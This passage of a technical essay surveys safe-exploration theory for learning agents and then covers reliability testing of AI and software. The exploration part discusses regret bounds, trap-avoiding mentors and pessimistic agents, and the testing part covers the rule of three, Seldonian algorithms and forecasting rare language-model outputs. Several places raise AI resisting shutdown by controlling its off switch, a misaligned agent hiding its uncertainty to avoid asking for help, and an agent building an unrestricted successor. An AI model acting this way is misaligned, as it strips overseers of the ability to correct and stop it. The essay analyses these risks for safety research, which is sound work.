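Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, finds this argument suspiciously easy, although he can't point to a specific flaw in it. Proofs of regret bounds look like ordinary statistics and don't deal with deception or an AI that resists shutdown. Byrnes expects these problems to come up in proofs for algorithms as capable as people. He argues that to invent new concepts, a system has to choose what to think about and pursue lines of thought that prove useful. Such a system has goals of its own while it learns, and it could find that controlling its off switch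 helps it learn more. Anyone trying to prove a regret bound for it would have to solve that problem first. Byrnes thinks an algorithm that only adjusts the weights on a list of hypotheses may well avoid the danger, but will never reach human ability.

Kosoy holds that any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning must have regret that vanishes in the long run under some natural prior. On this view, today's deep learning systems already satisfy such bounds, and researchers just don't know how to describe the right prior yet. A regret bound holds whatever goes on inside the algorithm, which answers part of the objection, but not Byrnes's doubt that anyone can prove a bound for a highly capable system without confronting the dangerous parts.

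Kosoy has also pointed out that a regret bound guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail. Suppose an AI learns its user's beliefs and acts on them, and its regret bound assumes it can model those beliefs accurately. If the beliefs are too complex for it to model, the bound no longer applies. The AI might then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without being capable enough to know that it shouldn't.

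Kosoy therefore proposes a separate criterion, which must hold in any world that meets some basic assumptions, such as that a baseline policy is fairly safe. Let $S$ be some event the AI can observe. Compare following the baseline until $S$ with following the AI until $S$, where in both cases the policy that is best by the user's beliefs takes over afterwards. The AI's dangerousness is

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \pi_{\text{base}\to S}]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \pi_{\text{learn}\to S}].$$

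If this is zero or negative for every $S$, running the AI leaves things no worse than not running it.

The switch at $S$ matters because an AI can do well for a while and still destroy later opportunities. Suppose a faulty batch now ruins the plant for good, and an agent uses the new procedure for the first 100 of 1,000 batches. With a fault rate of 1 in 2,000, it earns an expected 926 over those batches, compared with 600 for the standard procedure. But it has a 4.9% chance of destroying the plant, and the remaining 900 batches are worth about 8,125 under the best policy. When those later batches are included, the agent's dangerousness is about 70, and it fails the test.

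Kosoy thinks an AI might satisfy the criterion by checking how well it predicts the user's answers to randomly chosen questions, taking only actions that this evidence shows to be safe, and otherwise following the baseline. But Kosoy also thinks this might be impossible, because the AI can become confident about how the user would answer a question but can't rule out, in the worst case, that some argument it hasn't considered would change the user's mind.

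## Can a learning agent be guaranteed to avoid irreversible mistakes?

Under Kosoy's proposal, an AI follows a trusted baseline policy whenever it lacks evidence that an action is safe. This gives up some performance, but several theorems show that even a good learning algorithm can't do without the baseline, at least if the designers want a guarantee across a broad class of environments. An agent that learns only by trying things has to take an action to find out whether it is irreversible. In the main positive results, the agent therefore has a mentor that it can consult or hand control to.

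### Low regret and certain disaster

Suppose an agent's payoff at each step is its chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. A perfectly safe policy earns 1 per step. Over 10,000 steps, an agent with a 1% chance of disaster at each step earns 9,900, so its regret is 100, the square root of the number of steps. Learning theorists usually regard regret of $\sqrt T$ as very good. But the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is

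$$0.99^{10{,}000}\approx 2\times 10^{-44}.$$

If the risk per step is $1/\sqrt T$, a longer horizon $T$ drives average regret towards zero, but it also drives the chance of survival, about $e^{-\sqrt T}$, towards zero. To survive nearly as often as a safe policy, the agent needs its total regret, not just its average regret, to approach zero. Over 10,000 steps, limiting the total chance of disaster to 1% allows a risk of only about one in a million per step.

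Some definitions of regret also leave out the lasting loss from falling into a trap. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many theorems divide time into episodes and, in each one, compare the agent with the best policy starting from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has blown up the chemical plant is then compared only with policies that also start from the ruins and earn nothing. Algorithms with this kind of guarantee over broad enough classes of environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they come across.

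### Why a thorough learner tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a much weaker goal than low regret is dangerous. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected future reward after that history, scaled between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from there. Past mistakes don't count under this definition, so an agent that has destroyed itself satisfies it.

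Cohen and his coauthors make one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's expected future reward never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum. They prove that every event is then certain either to happen or to become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with some fixed probability. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because almost any real freedom to act includes the freedom to harm oneself.

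The proof compares two environments. Suppose an agent in a plant pulls an unmarked lever five times and then never again. A second plant could behave identically until the sixth pull and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same things in both plants, so it never makes the sixth pull in the second plant either, and it always falls short of the best policy there. Because the second plant is computable, the agent is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pulling the lever forever, and the same is true of every computable sequence of actions in every recurring situation. If some sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

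Posterior sampling, the method that Kosoy and Taylor argued about, is one of the agents that try everything in this way. It is optimal only on average over time. For such agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the result, which requires that the agent's opportunities to cause the event not become too rare.

The theorem gives no timescale, and it relies on environments that few designers would take seriously. One of its authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never settle the question. An agent that maximises expected utility can behave the same way. In an example from the paper, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having already come, and its discount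 factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 102/103 sure that the action will never pay. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

This agent is right to stop, given its own prior. The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to it because it gives up any guarantee of eventually doing well in every environment. Whether it also avoids traps depends on the prior.

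### Why occasional questions aren't enough

A mentor can warn the agent about the lever, but the agent still has to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that sees a situation $x_t$ at each step and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who demonstrates one. If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

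$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the expected regret in the worst case goes to 1. In other words, the mentor is certain to be safe and the agent is almost certain not to be.

To apply the construction to the plant, suppose that before each batch a dial settles at a random point on a scale divided into 10,000 bands. In each band, one of two procedures is perfectly safe, while the other has a risk of disaster that rises from zero at the band's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each band decided which procedure is safe there, so knowing which is safe in one band reveals nothing about the others.

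Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million batches. It learns about at most 1,000 bands and has to guess in the others, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 batches. Each wrong choice has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a disaster, so the expected number of disasters is 11.25. The agent's chance of avoiding disaster entirely is about 1 in 77,000.

Each mistake in this example is mild, and risk changes only gradually as the dial moves. The agent fails because the mentor's policy contains 10,000 unrelated facts. For longer runs, the proof uses more bands, and their number grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of batches. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that lets the agent learn more from each answer.

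### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy assumes that the agent has an advisor who never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and who in every state has a probability above $\varepsilon$ of taking an optimal action. The second requirement can be quite weak, since $\varepsilon$ could be 1 in 100. Where every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random is good enough.

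The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. As in posterior sampling, it follows the best policy for one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor doesn't enter traps. Otherwise the agent delegates, letting the advisor act while it watches. With the two buttons from Section 2, the agent would delegate once and learn which button leads to heaven without pressing either itself.

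Each delegation gives the agent at least a minimum amount of information. The total information to be gained about which of $N$ hypotheses is true is limited, so the number of delegations is too. To keep that number low, the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. It might drop the true hypothesis, but the chance of this, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

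With regret on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound for every hypothesis on the list is

$$C\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ reflects how much a recoverable mistake can cost. Regret goes to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a patient agent does almost as well as the best policy, even if the advisor is mediocre. The bound is loose, though. Because of the $N^6$, an agent with ten hypotheses needs a horizon of well over a million steps before the bound drops below 1, even if $C$ is 1. The designers also have to fix the horizon in advance, and the theorem covers only finite lists of states, whereas an agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

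### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues use no prior over environments. They assume instead that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalization. If situations are points in an $n$-dimensional space, there must be a constant $\lambda$ such that

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|.$$

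They also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the plant's engineer uses the new procedure below some temperature and the standard one above it. The agent knows that the rule has this form, but not the temperature. The VC dimension $d$ is a common measure of how rich such a class is. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. It is 1 for temperature rules, but it equals the number of bands in the example with the dial. If the class is only required to have finite $d$, the situations must also be spread out to some degree, measured by a parameter $\sigma$. Under a stricter condition on the class, an adversary may choose the situations freely.

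The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and picks one at random at each step, favouring those with more weight. From time to time it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. It also records unfamiliar situations and what the mentor did in them. Before taking an action, it compares the present situation with the recorded ones in which the mentor took that action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor instead of acting.

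The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps each one cheap. When a single number such as temperature describes the situation, the agent makes about $T^{1/3}$ mistakes, and each adds about $T^{-2/3}$ to the risk. Over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each. The agent's total chance of catastrophe is then about 1 percentage point above the mentor's, and it asks about 100,000 questions. It manages this without ever observing how close it came to disaster. In $n$ dimensions the bound is

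$$\mathbb E[R_T]=O\Big(\frac{d\lambda}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\Big),$$

and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Both get much worse in higher dimensions. With ten, the same rough calculation for a million steps gives a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions, and the agent would need $10^{42}$ steps to bring its regret down to 0.01.

An agent usually has to do more than avoid catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether it could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. They define regret as the difference in total reward between a mentor and an agent that start in the same state and run separately, so an agent that falls into a trap is compared with a mentor who stayed out of it.

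Their proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that is given the mentor's action at every step. They show that the algorithm still works if it is given only a random sample of those actions, and then add a distance rule like the one above. In the last part of the proof, the catastrophe is drifting into states that the mentor would have been unlikely to reach. The agent loses at most about $T$ in reward if this happens, so if the total chance of it is $r$, the agent's regret is at most $(T+1)r$. This argument requires the environment's transitions to satisfy local generalization too.

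The resulting bounds on regret and questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. In one dimension, that is about 31,600 over a million steps. If the mentor receives a reward of 1 at every step and a trap gives no reward, an agent that falls into the trap in the first half of the run loses at least 500,000, so the chance of this is at most about 6%. The regret bound gives little protection against traps near the end, because by then the agent has little reward left to lose.

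### Pessimism about anything new

Bayesian agents can also use a mentor. Cohen and colleagues followed their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting its mentor act. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by watching, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Its safety depends on the mentor not exploring recklessly and on Mentee not acting recklessly when it acts alone.

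*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that second danger. Its agent has a prior over a countable class of world-models, which may include every computable one. At each step, the agent uses its current beliefs to select the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability exceeds some level $\beta$, such as 95%. It chooses a policy by maxmin expected utility over these models. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's expected value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

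Suppose the plant has never vented gas. One of the agent's models matches the true environment until the first venting and gives zero reward forever afterwards, so no data from before the first venting can count against it. As long as this model is in the set, any plan to vent gas has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. Leike and Hutter use a similar threat in their dogmatic priors to make an agent follow an arbitrary policy, but here the mentor can lead the agent into new situations.

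If the prior probability of this model is $w$, then with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

the agent never vents gas before the mentor has done so. The same holds for any event that is easy enough to compute, even if the designers can't describe it. But $w$ is likely to be tiny. If it is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Designers could improve on this by letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, since the agent's beliefs would then concentrate on models that fit the data.

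Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and defers less and less often, but they don't prove how quickly this happens. The agent can do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2, the agent comes to favour the better action, however pessimistic it is.

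### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gets a similar result from ordinary expected utility. The rewards the agent really receives lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, which never occurs. The prior $\xi$ covers all computable environments, with more weight on those with shorter programs. At step $t$, the agent goes through this procedure:

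1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest expected value it could get according to $\xi$. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
3. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly selected mentor takes over for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, however high the expected value is. This lets the agent learn from its mentors.
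4. If no mentor is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the agent gives a probability of $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever from now on. Since no reward exceeds 1, its expected value is at most

$$(1-q)-qL=1-(L+1)q,$$

which reaches −1 when $q=2/(L+1)$. With $L$ at one million, a probability of 1 in 500,000 is enough for a mentor to take over. The agent has learned to expect rewards near the top of its range, so anything new offers it a small gain and a huge possible loss.

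Novel events raise $q$ because of the way the prior assigns weights. If a short program can recognise the moment when the plant first vents gas, then a slightly longer one describes an environment that behaves normally until that moment and pays $-L$ ever after. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether an event $E$ has just occurred. The safety theorem is that, for some constant $C$, if

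$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the optimising policy never triggers $E$ until a mentor has. This holds for every possible history, so it has no failure probability, unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem. The restriction loosens as precedents build up. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must have caused all of the first 36 occurrences before the optimising policy can cause one.

The $L$ required for the guarantee doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. An event that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the length of a fairly long sentence, needs an $L$ above $10^{301}$. The expected number of safety handovers is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior probability of the true environment. This bound also doubles with each extra bit, but it doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so handovers eventually become rare.

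The scheduled turns also take up a lot of the mentors' time. By the millionth step, with a discount factor of 0.99, a turn lasts about 230 steps and has a 1 in 100 chance of starting at each step when no mentor is in control. Mentors are therefore still in control about 70% of the time. Their share falls below 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

In return, the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor. The number of the first $T$ steps at which some mentor would do better by a given margin grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. This bound compares the mentor and the agent from the agent's current position, which could already be a trap, so only the safety theorem shows that the agent has stayed out of traps.

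| Agent | What the mentor must do | What the world must be like | What the theorems promise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegative agent | Avoid traps and sometimes act optimally | It matches one of a finite list of hypotheses | Close to the best possible reward, with few delegations | Very long horizons, even for short lists |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Be almost always safe and follow a learnable rule | Similar situations call for similar actions | A total risk of catastrophe close to the mentor's | Many questions in high dimensions |
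| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follow a learnable rule with good results | The same, including how states change | A total reward close to the mentor's, without resets | Many questions in high dimensions |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | Never cause the catastrophe | It is in a countable class of models | Probably never the first to cause an event in a given class | Intractable, and no rate of improvement |
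| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | Never cause the catastrophe | It is computable | Never the first to cause a simple event | Incomputable, and $L$ doubles with each bit |

### Is there a safe mentor to ask?

All of these agents depend on their mentors for safety. Suppose the plant's engineer misses 1 fault in 100, and 1 batch in 2,000 is faulty. Following the engineer then leads to disaster on 1 batch in 200,000. The chance of a disaster is about 0.5% over 1,000 batches and about 99.3% over a million, so even an agent with no regret relative to this engineer would almost certainly destroy the plant eventually. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that it may be better not to build the application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

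This assumption is more reasonable because a mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues observe that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complex and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, but might not notice the danger if an AI proposed them. An overseer who only vetoes bad proposals could miss these sequences, but an agent that avoids whatever its mentor has never done would not carry them out.

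Handing over control creates another problem, because the mentor inherits a situation that the agent helped create. A mentor who is very safe when acting alone may not know how to recover from that situation, just as a driver who never goes fast enough to skid may not know how to recover from a skid. The last two theorems in the table also depend on who takes the final action. If the agent brings the plant to the edge of an explosion and the mentor then makes the wrong move, the mentor has triggered the event and the theorems still hold. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* notes that mentors inherit the past actions of other policies, and leaves open how feasible it is for them never to cause a catastrophe. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

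People may be slow to answer or have too many agents to supervise. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing, or follow some safe fallback, until help arrives. Plaut also describes a theorem, proved with Liaw in 2026, for an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a payoff of zero. The agent acts only in situations that are familiar enough, and gradually learns when to abstain even in those. The theorem assumes that payoffs change gradually as situations become less familiar, and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, so actions can't affect later situations. Losses can be large, but there are no traps, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes.

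A misaligned agent might also hide its uncertainty to avoid asking. Plaut accepts this and intends the approach for training agents that want to learn their true objective, not for catching agents that already have a bad one.

### Can the agent tell what is new?

The algorithms that use local generalization need an exact measure of how similar two situations are. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues argue that the two spots were never similar, and that a good measure should put them far apart. This preserves the local generalization assumption, but the measure must then already reflect where the dangers are. The agent doesn't need to know the whole measure, only how far it is from the nearest relevant example. Even that is difficult, and Plaut and colleagues describe detecting unfamiliar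 inputs as a major open problem.

Tests in the video game CoinRun support this. Plaut and coauthors used an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent collected the coin about 95% of the time in training, but when they moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and headed for the right-hand wall. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtle change. One of the two best methods was to ask at each step with a fixed probability, which made an agent more likely to get help the longer it took, but this works only because running to the wall does no harm.

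The Bayesian agents don't need a measure of similarity, because they treat an event as new if a simple program can identify its first occurrence. But that definition doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. The Golden Handcuffs agent therefore won't achieve a valuable result that a simple program can detect if no mentor can perform well enough to achieve it. More capable mentors would help if the designers could establish that those mentors were safe.

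Computation is a problem for almost all of these agents. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm works through its whole list of candidate policies. With one-dimensional situations, a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the upper bound on that list's length is about $10^{56}$. Kosoy's agent can run if its list of hypotheses is short, but a short list is unlikely to contain the true hypothesis. The Golden Handcuffs agent's prior covers every computable environment, and no computer can calculate with it exactly.

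*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* suggests that neural networks may approximate this kind of prior well enough for practical use. But an approximation could easily lose the safety guarantee, because the agent's caution comes from hypotheses with very low probabilities, 1 in 500,000 in the example above and far lower for events that take longer to describe. A method that saves effort by ignoring improbable hypotheses would probably discard these first, and the agent's ordinary performance would not reveal that they were missing.

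## What can tests and data establish about rare catastrophes?

An agent that had lost its caution through approximation would still do well on ordinary days, so its designers would need another way to detect the loss. They could run the agent under supervision and count how often it causes, or would have caused, a catastrophe. This works well in the chemical plant, because the agent can ask the engineer about every batch and build up a record of faults without any explosions. The designers then have to decide how long a clean record must be before the agent may use the new procedure without asking.

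### Counting sound batches

If each batch has a fault with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ sound batches in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 sound batches the bound is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. If $p$ is below 1 in 1,006, the new procedure is better than asking. It takes about 3,010 sound batches to bring the bound down that far, but the designers in Section 4 who started with a uniform prior switched after only 1,005.

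The gap comes mainly from the choice of criterion rather than from Bayes' rule. The smaller number is where the expected payoffs cross, while the larger one limits the chance of approving a plant that should have kept asking. After 1,005 sound batches, those designers are only about 63% sure that $p$ is below 1 in 1,006. They switch because their average estimate of $p$ has fallen to 1 in 1,007, which gives the new procedure the higher expected utility. To be 95% sure, they would also need about 3,010 batches.

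| True fault rate | Chance of 1,005 sound batches in a row | Chance of 3,010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 60% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,006 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 13% | 0.2% |

The longer test is much better at catching a bad plant, but it also fails nearly four out of five plants with a rate of 1 in 2,000, even though the new procedure would have been the better choice for them.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, for a frequentist, 95% confidence means that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. For a Bayesian, it means that software that has passed is 95% likely to be better than the bound. These two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose 99 plants in 100 have a fault rate of 1 in 500 and the rest have a rate of 1 in 2,000. Very few of the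 worse plants pass the longer test, but they are so common that they make up about 52% of the plants that pass.

### Systems too reliable to test

The plant's threshold is mild. Designers who want at most a 1% chance of any disaster in a run of $N$ batches need $p$ to be below about $1/(100N)$. By the rule of three, they need about $300N$ sound batches to be 95% confident of that, so the test has to be about 300 times as long as the run.

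Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Flying nonstop, a single aircraft would need about 342,000 years to complete three billion failure-free hours, and 10,000 aircraft would need about 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses calculations like this to argue that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software.

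They also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but these still require far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. But in experiments, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Measuring how often versions fail together is as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system, so designers would have to assume independence without being able to check it.

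Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. With a uniform prior on $p$, the chance that the next $m$ batches are all sound, after $n$ sound ones, is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this is just over one half. A system that has worked for a year without failing therefore has roughly an even chance of working for another year. To claim much higher reliability, an assessor must have believed before the test that the system was almost that reliable.

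Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a target failure probability like one in a billion makes no sense for AI alignment, because researchers lack base rates, clear definitions of failure and stable conditions. A capable system can also receive effectively unlimited inputs, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

### The worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs

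If prior belief has to do so much of the work, designers should at least avoid claiming more of it than they can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for a few statements, such as "we are 90% confident that $p$ is at most 1 in 2,000", and then considers every prior that agrees with those statements. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the lowest probability that any of these priors gives to $m$ future successes after $k$ successes and no failures:

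$$\inf_{\text{priors}}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{m+k}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{k}\big]}.$$

The priors form a credal set, and the assessor accepts the software only if even the worst of them gives an acceptable probability.

Given the 90% statement above, the plant's designers should switch to the new procedure after about 80 sound batches. Before any testing, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of its weight on $p=1$, meaning every batch is faulty. One sound batch rules that out. After 80, the worst prior puts the 10% on a fault rate of about 1 in 75, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a fault by now and a much lower one would do less harm.

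The result is very sensitive to the designers' stated beliefs. If they are only 50% confident that $p$ is at most 1 in 2,000, they need about 560 sound batches. If they are 90% confident that $p$ is at most 1 in 1,000, no number is enough, because the worst prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000. Data can't push the estimate below the lowest rate to which the worst prior gives any weight, and here that rate is above the switching point.

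Salako and Muhammad stress that this kind of conservatism is relative. The worst prior depends on the observations and on the claim the assessor wants to make, so it doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. The assessor updates each prior separately and then looks for the worst case, so the method can also lead to the reversals over time that Section 5 described for Ellsberg's urn.

Confidence that software has no dangerous faults at all supports especially strong forecasts of its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose to test a theory that turns this confidence into a conservative forecast. If software is 90% likely to be free of such faults, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs. If it then handles $k$ demands without failing, its chance of handling another $k$ is at least 97.4%, whatever its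 failure rate would be if it did have a fault, compared with one half under a uniform prior.

The 90% figure has to come from judgement about how people built the software, and an argument for it may contain a mistake like the ones in Section 4. It is also hard to see how designers could justify such a number for a language model, whose outputs are partly random and which nobody wrote line by line.

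### When faults come in runs

All these calculations assume that batches are independent. Salako and Zhao replace this with a model in which $\lambda$ is the chance that a faulty batch follows another faulty one. The chance of $n$ sound batches is then

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Suppose 1 batch in 100 is faulty, but faults come in runs that last 100 batches on average, so $\lambda$ is 0.99. The plant then has a 73% chance of producing 3,010 sound batches in a row. If faults were independent, the chance would be less than one in ten trillion. Salako and Zhao apply conservative Bayesian inference to $\lambda$ as well as $p$. In their example, a nuclear power plant's protection system, they find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

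*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that failure-free testing may eventually lower confidence in a system. For example, designers might be 99% sure that faults occur independently in 1 in 2,000 batches. They give the other 1% to a hidden condition that makes either every batch faulty or none, with a 1 in 10 chance of every batch being faulty. After 10,000 sound batches, their confidence in the rate of 1 in 2,000 drops from 99% to 43%, because even that low rate would probably have produced a few faults by then. If a hidden condition is keeping the batches sound, they will stay sound while it lasts, but the record doesn't show what will happen when it changes.

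### Algorithms that can return no solution

Instead of testing an agent after building it, designers can make the test part of the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, call an algorithm Seldonian if it lets its user define undesirable behaviour and limit the probability of it. The user supplies a function $g$ that is above zero when a solution behaves undesirably, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns from data $D$, it must satisfy

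$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

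Keeping the safety data separate prevents the optimizer's curse described in Section 4, because the algorithm can't choose a candidate based on a lucky result in the safety test. This protection disappears if the designers keep proposing new candidates until one passes. If 20 bad candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

In one experiment, algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from their entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within a set limit, with a small loss of accuracy, and returned no solution when they had too little data. In a second experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes and were required not to make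 low blood sugar more frequent. A standard learning algorithm often violated this requirement, while the Seldonian one kept violations within its 5% limit.

Biased predictions and low blood sugar are common enough to show up in data. What data can establish about rare disasters depends largely on how the algorithm calculates its bound. Suppose every batch in the safety data is sound, and the plant's designers require the new procedure to have an expected payoff of at least 6, which is what the standard procedure earns.

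| Method for the 95% bound | Sound batches needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of payoffs | about 95,500 |
| Exact calculation for sound and faulty batches | 755 |
| Student's $t$, which assumes roughly normal averages | 2 |

Thomas and colleagues allow approximations like Student's $t$, but call the resulting algorithms "quasi-Seldonian". The approximation fails badly here because the sound batches all have the same payoff, so the sample variance is zero and the confidence interval has zero width, as if the estimate were exact.

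The plant's data are also unusually helpful because the engineer's answers show what the new procedure would have earned on each batch. Data from an old policy that never took some action usually can't show what that action would do, so returning no solution is the right result.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing has gone wrong, but near misses contain more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses them to predict what a language model will do over far more queries than anyone has tested. A model's response to a query is partly random, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad output. One wording of a request for a chlorine gas recipe might succeed once in a million attempts, and another once in a thousand.

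Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples, suggests that the top scores should follow a straight line. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

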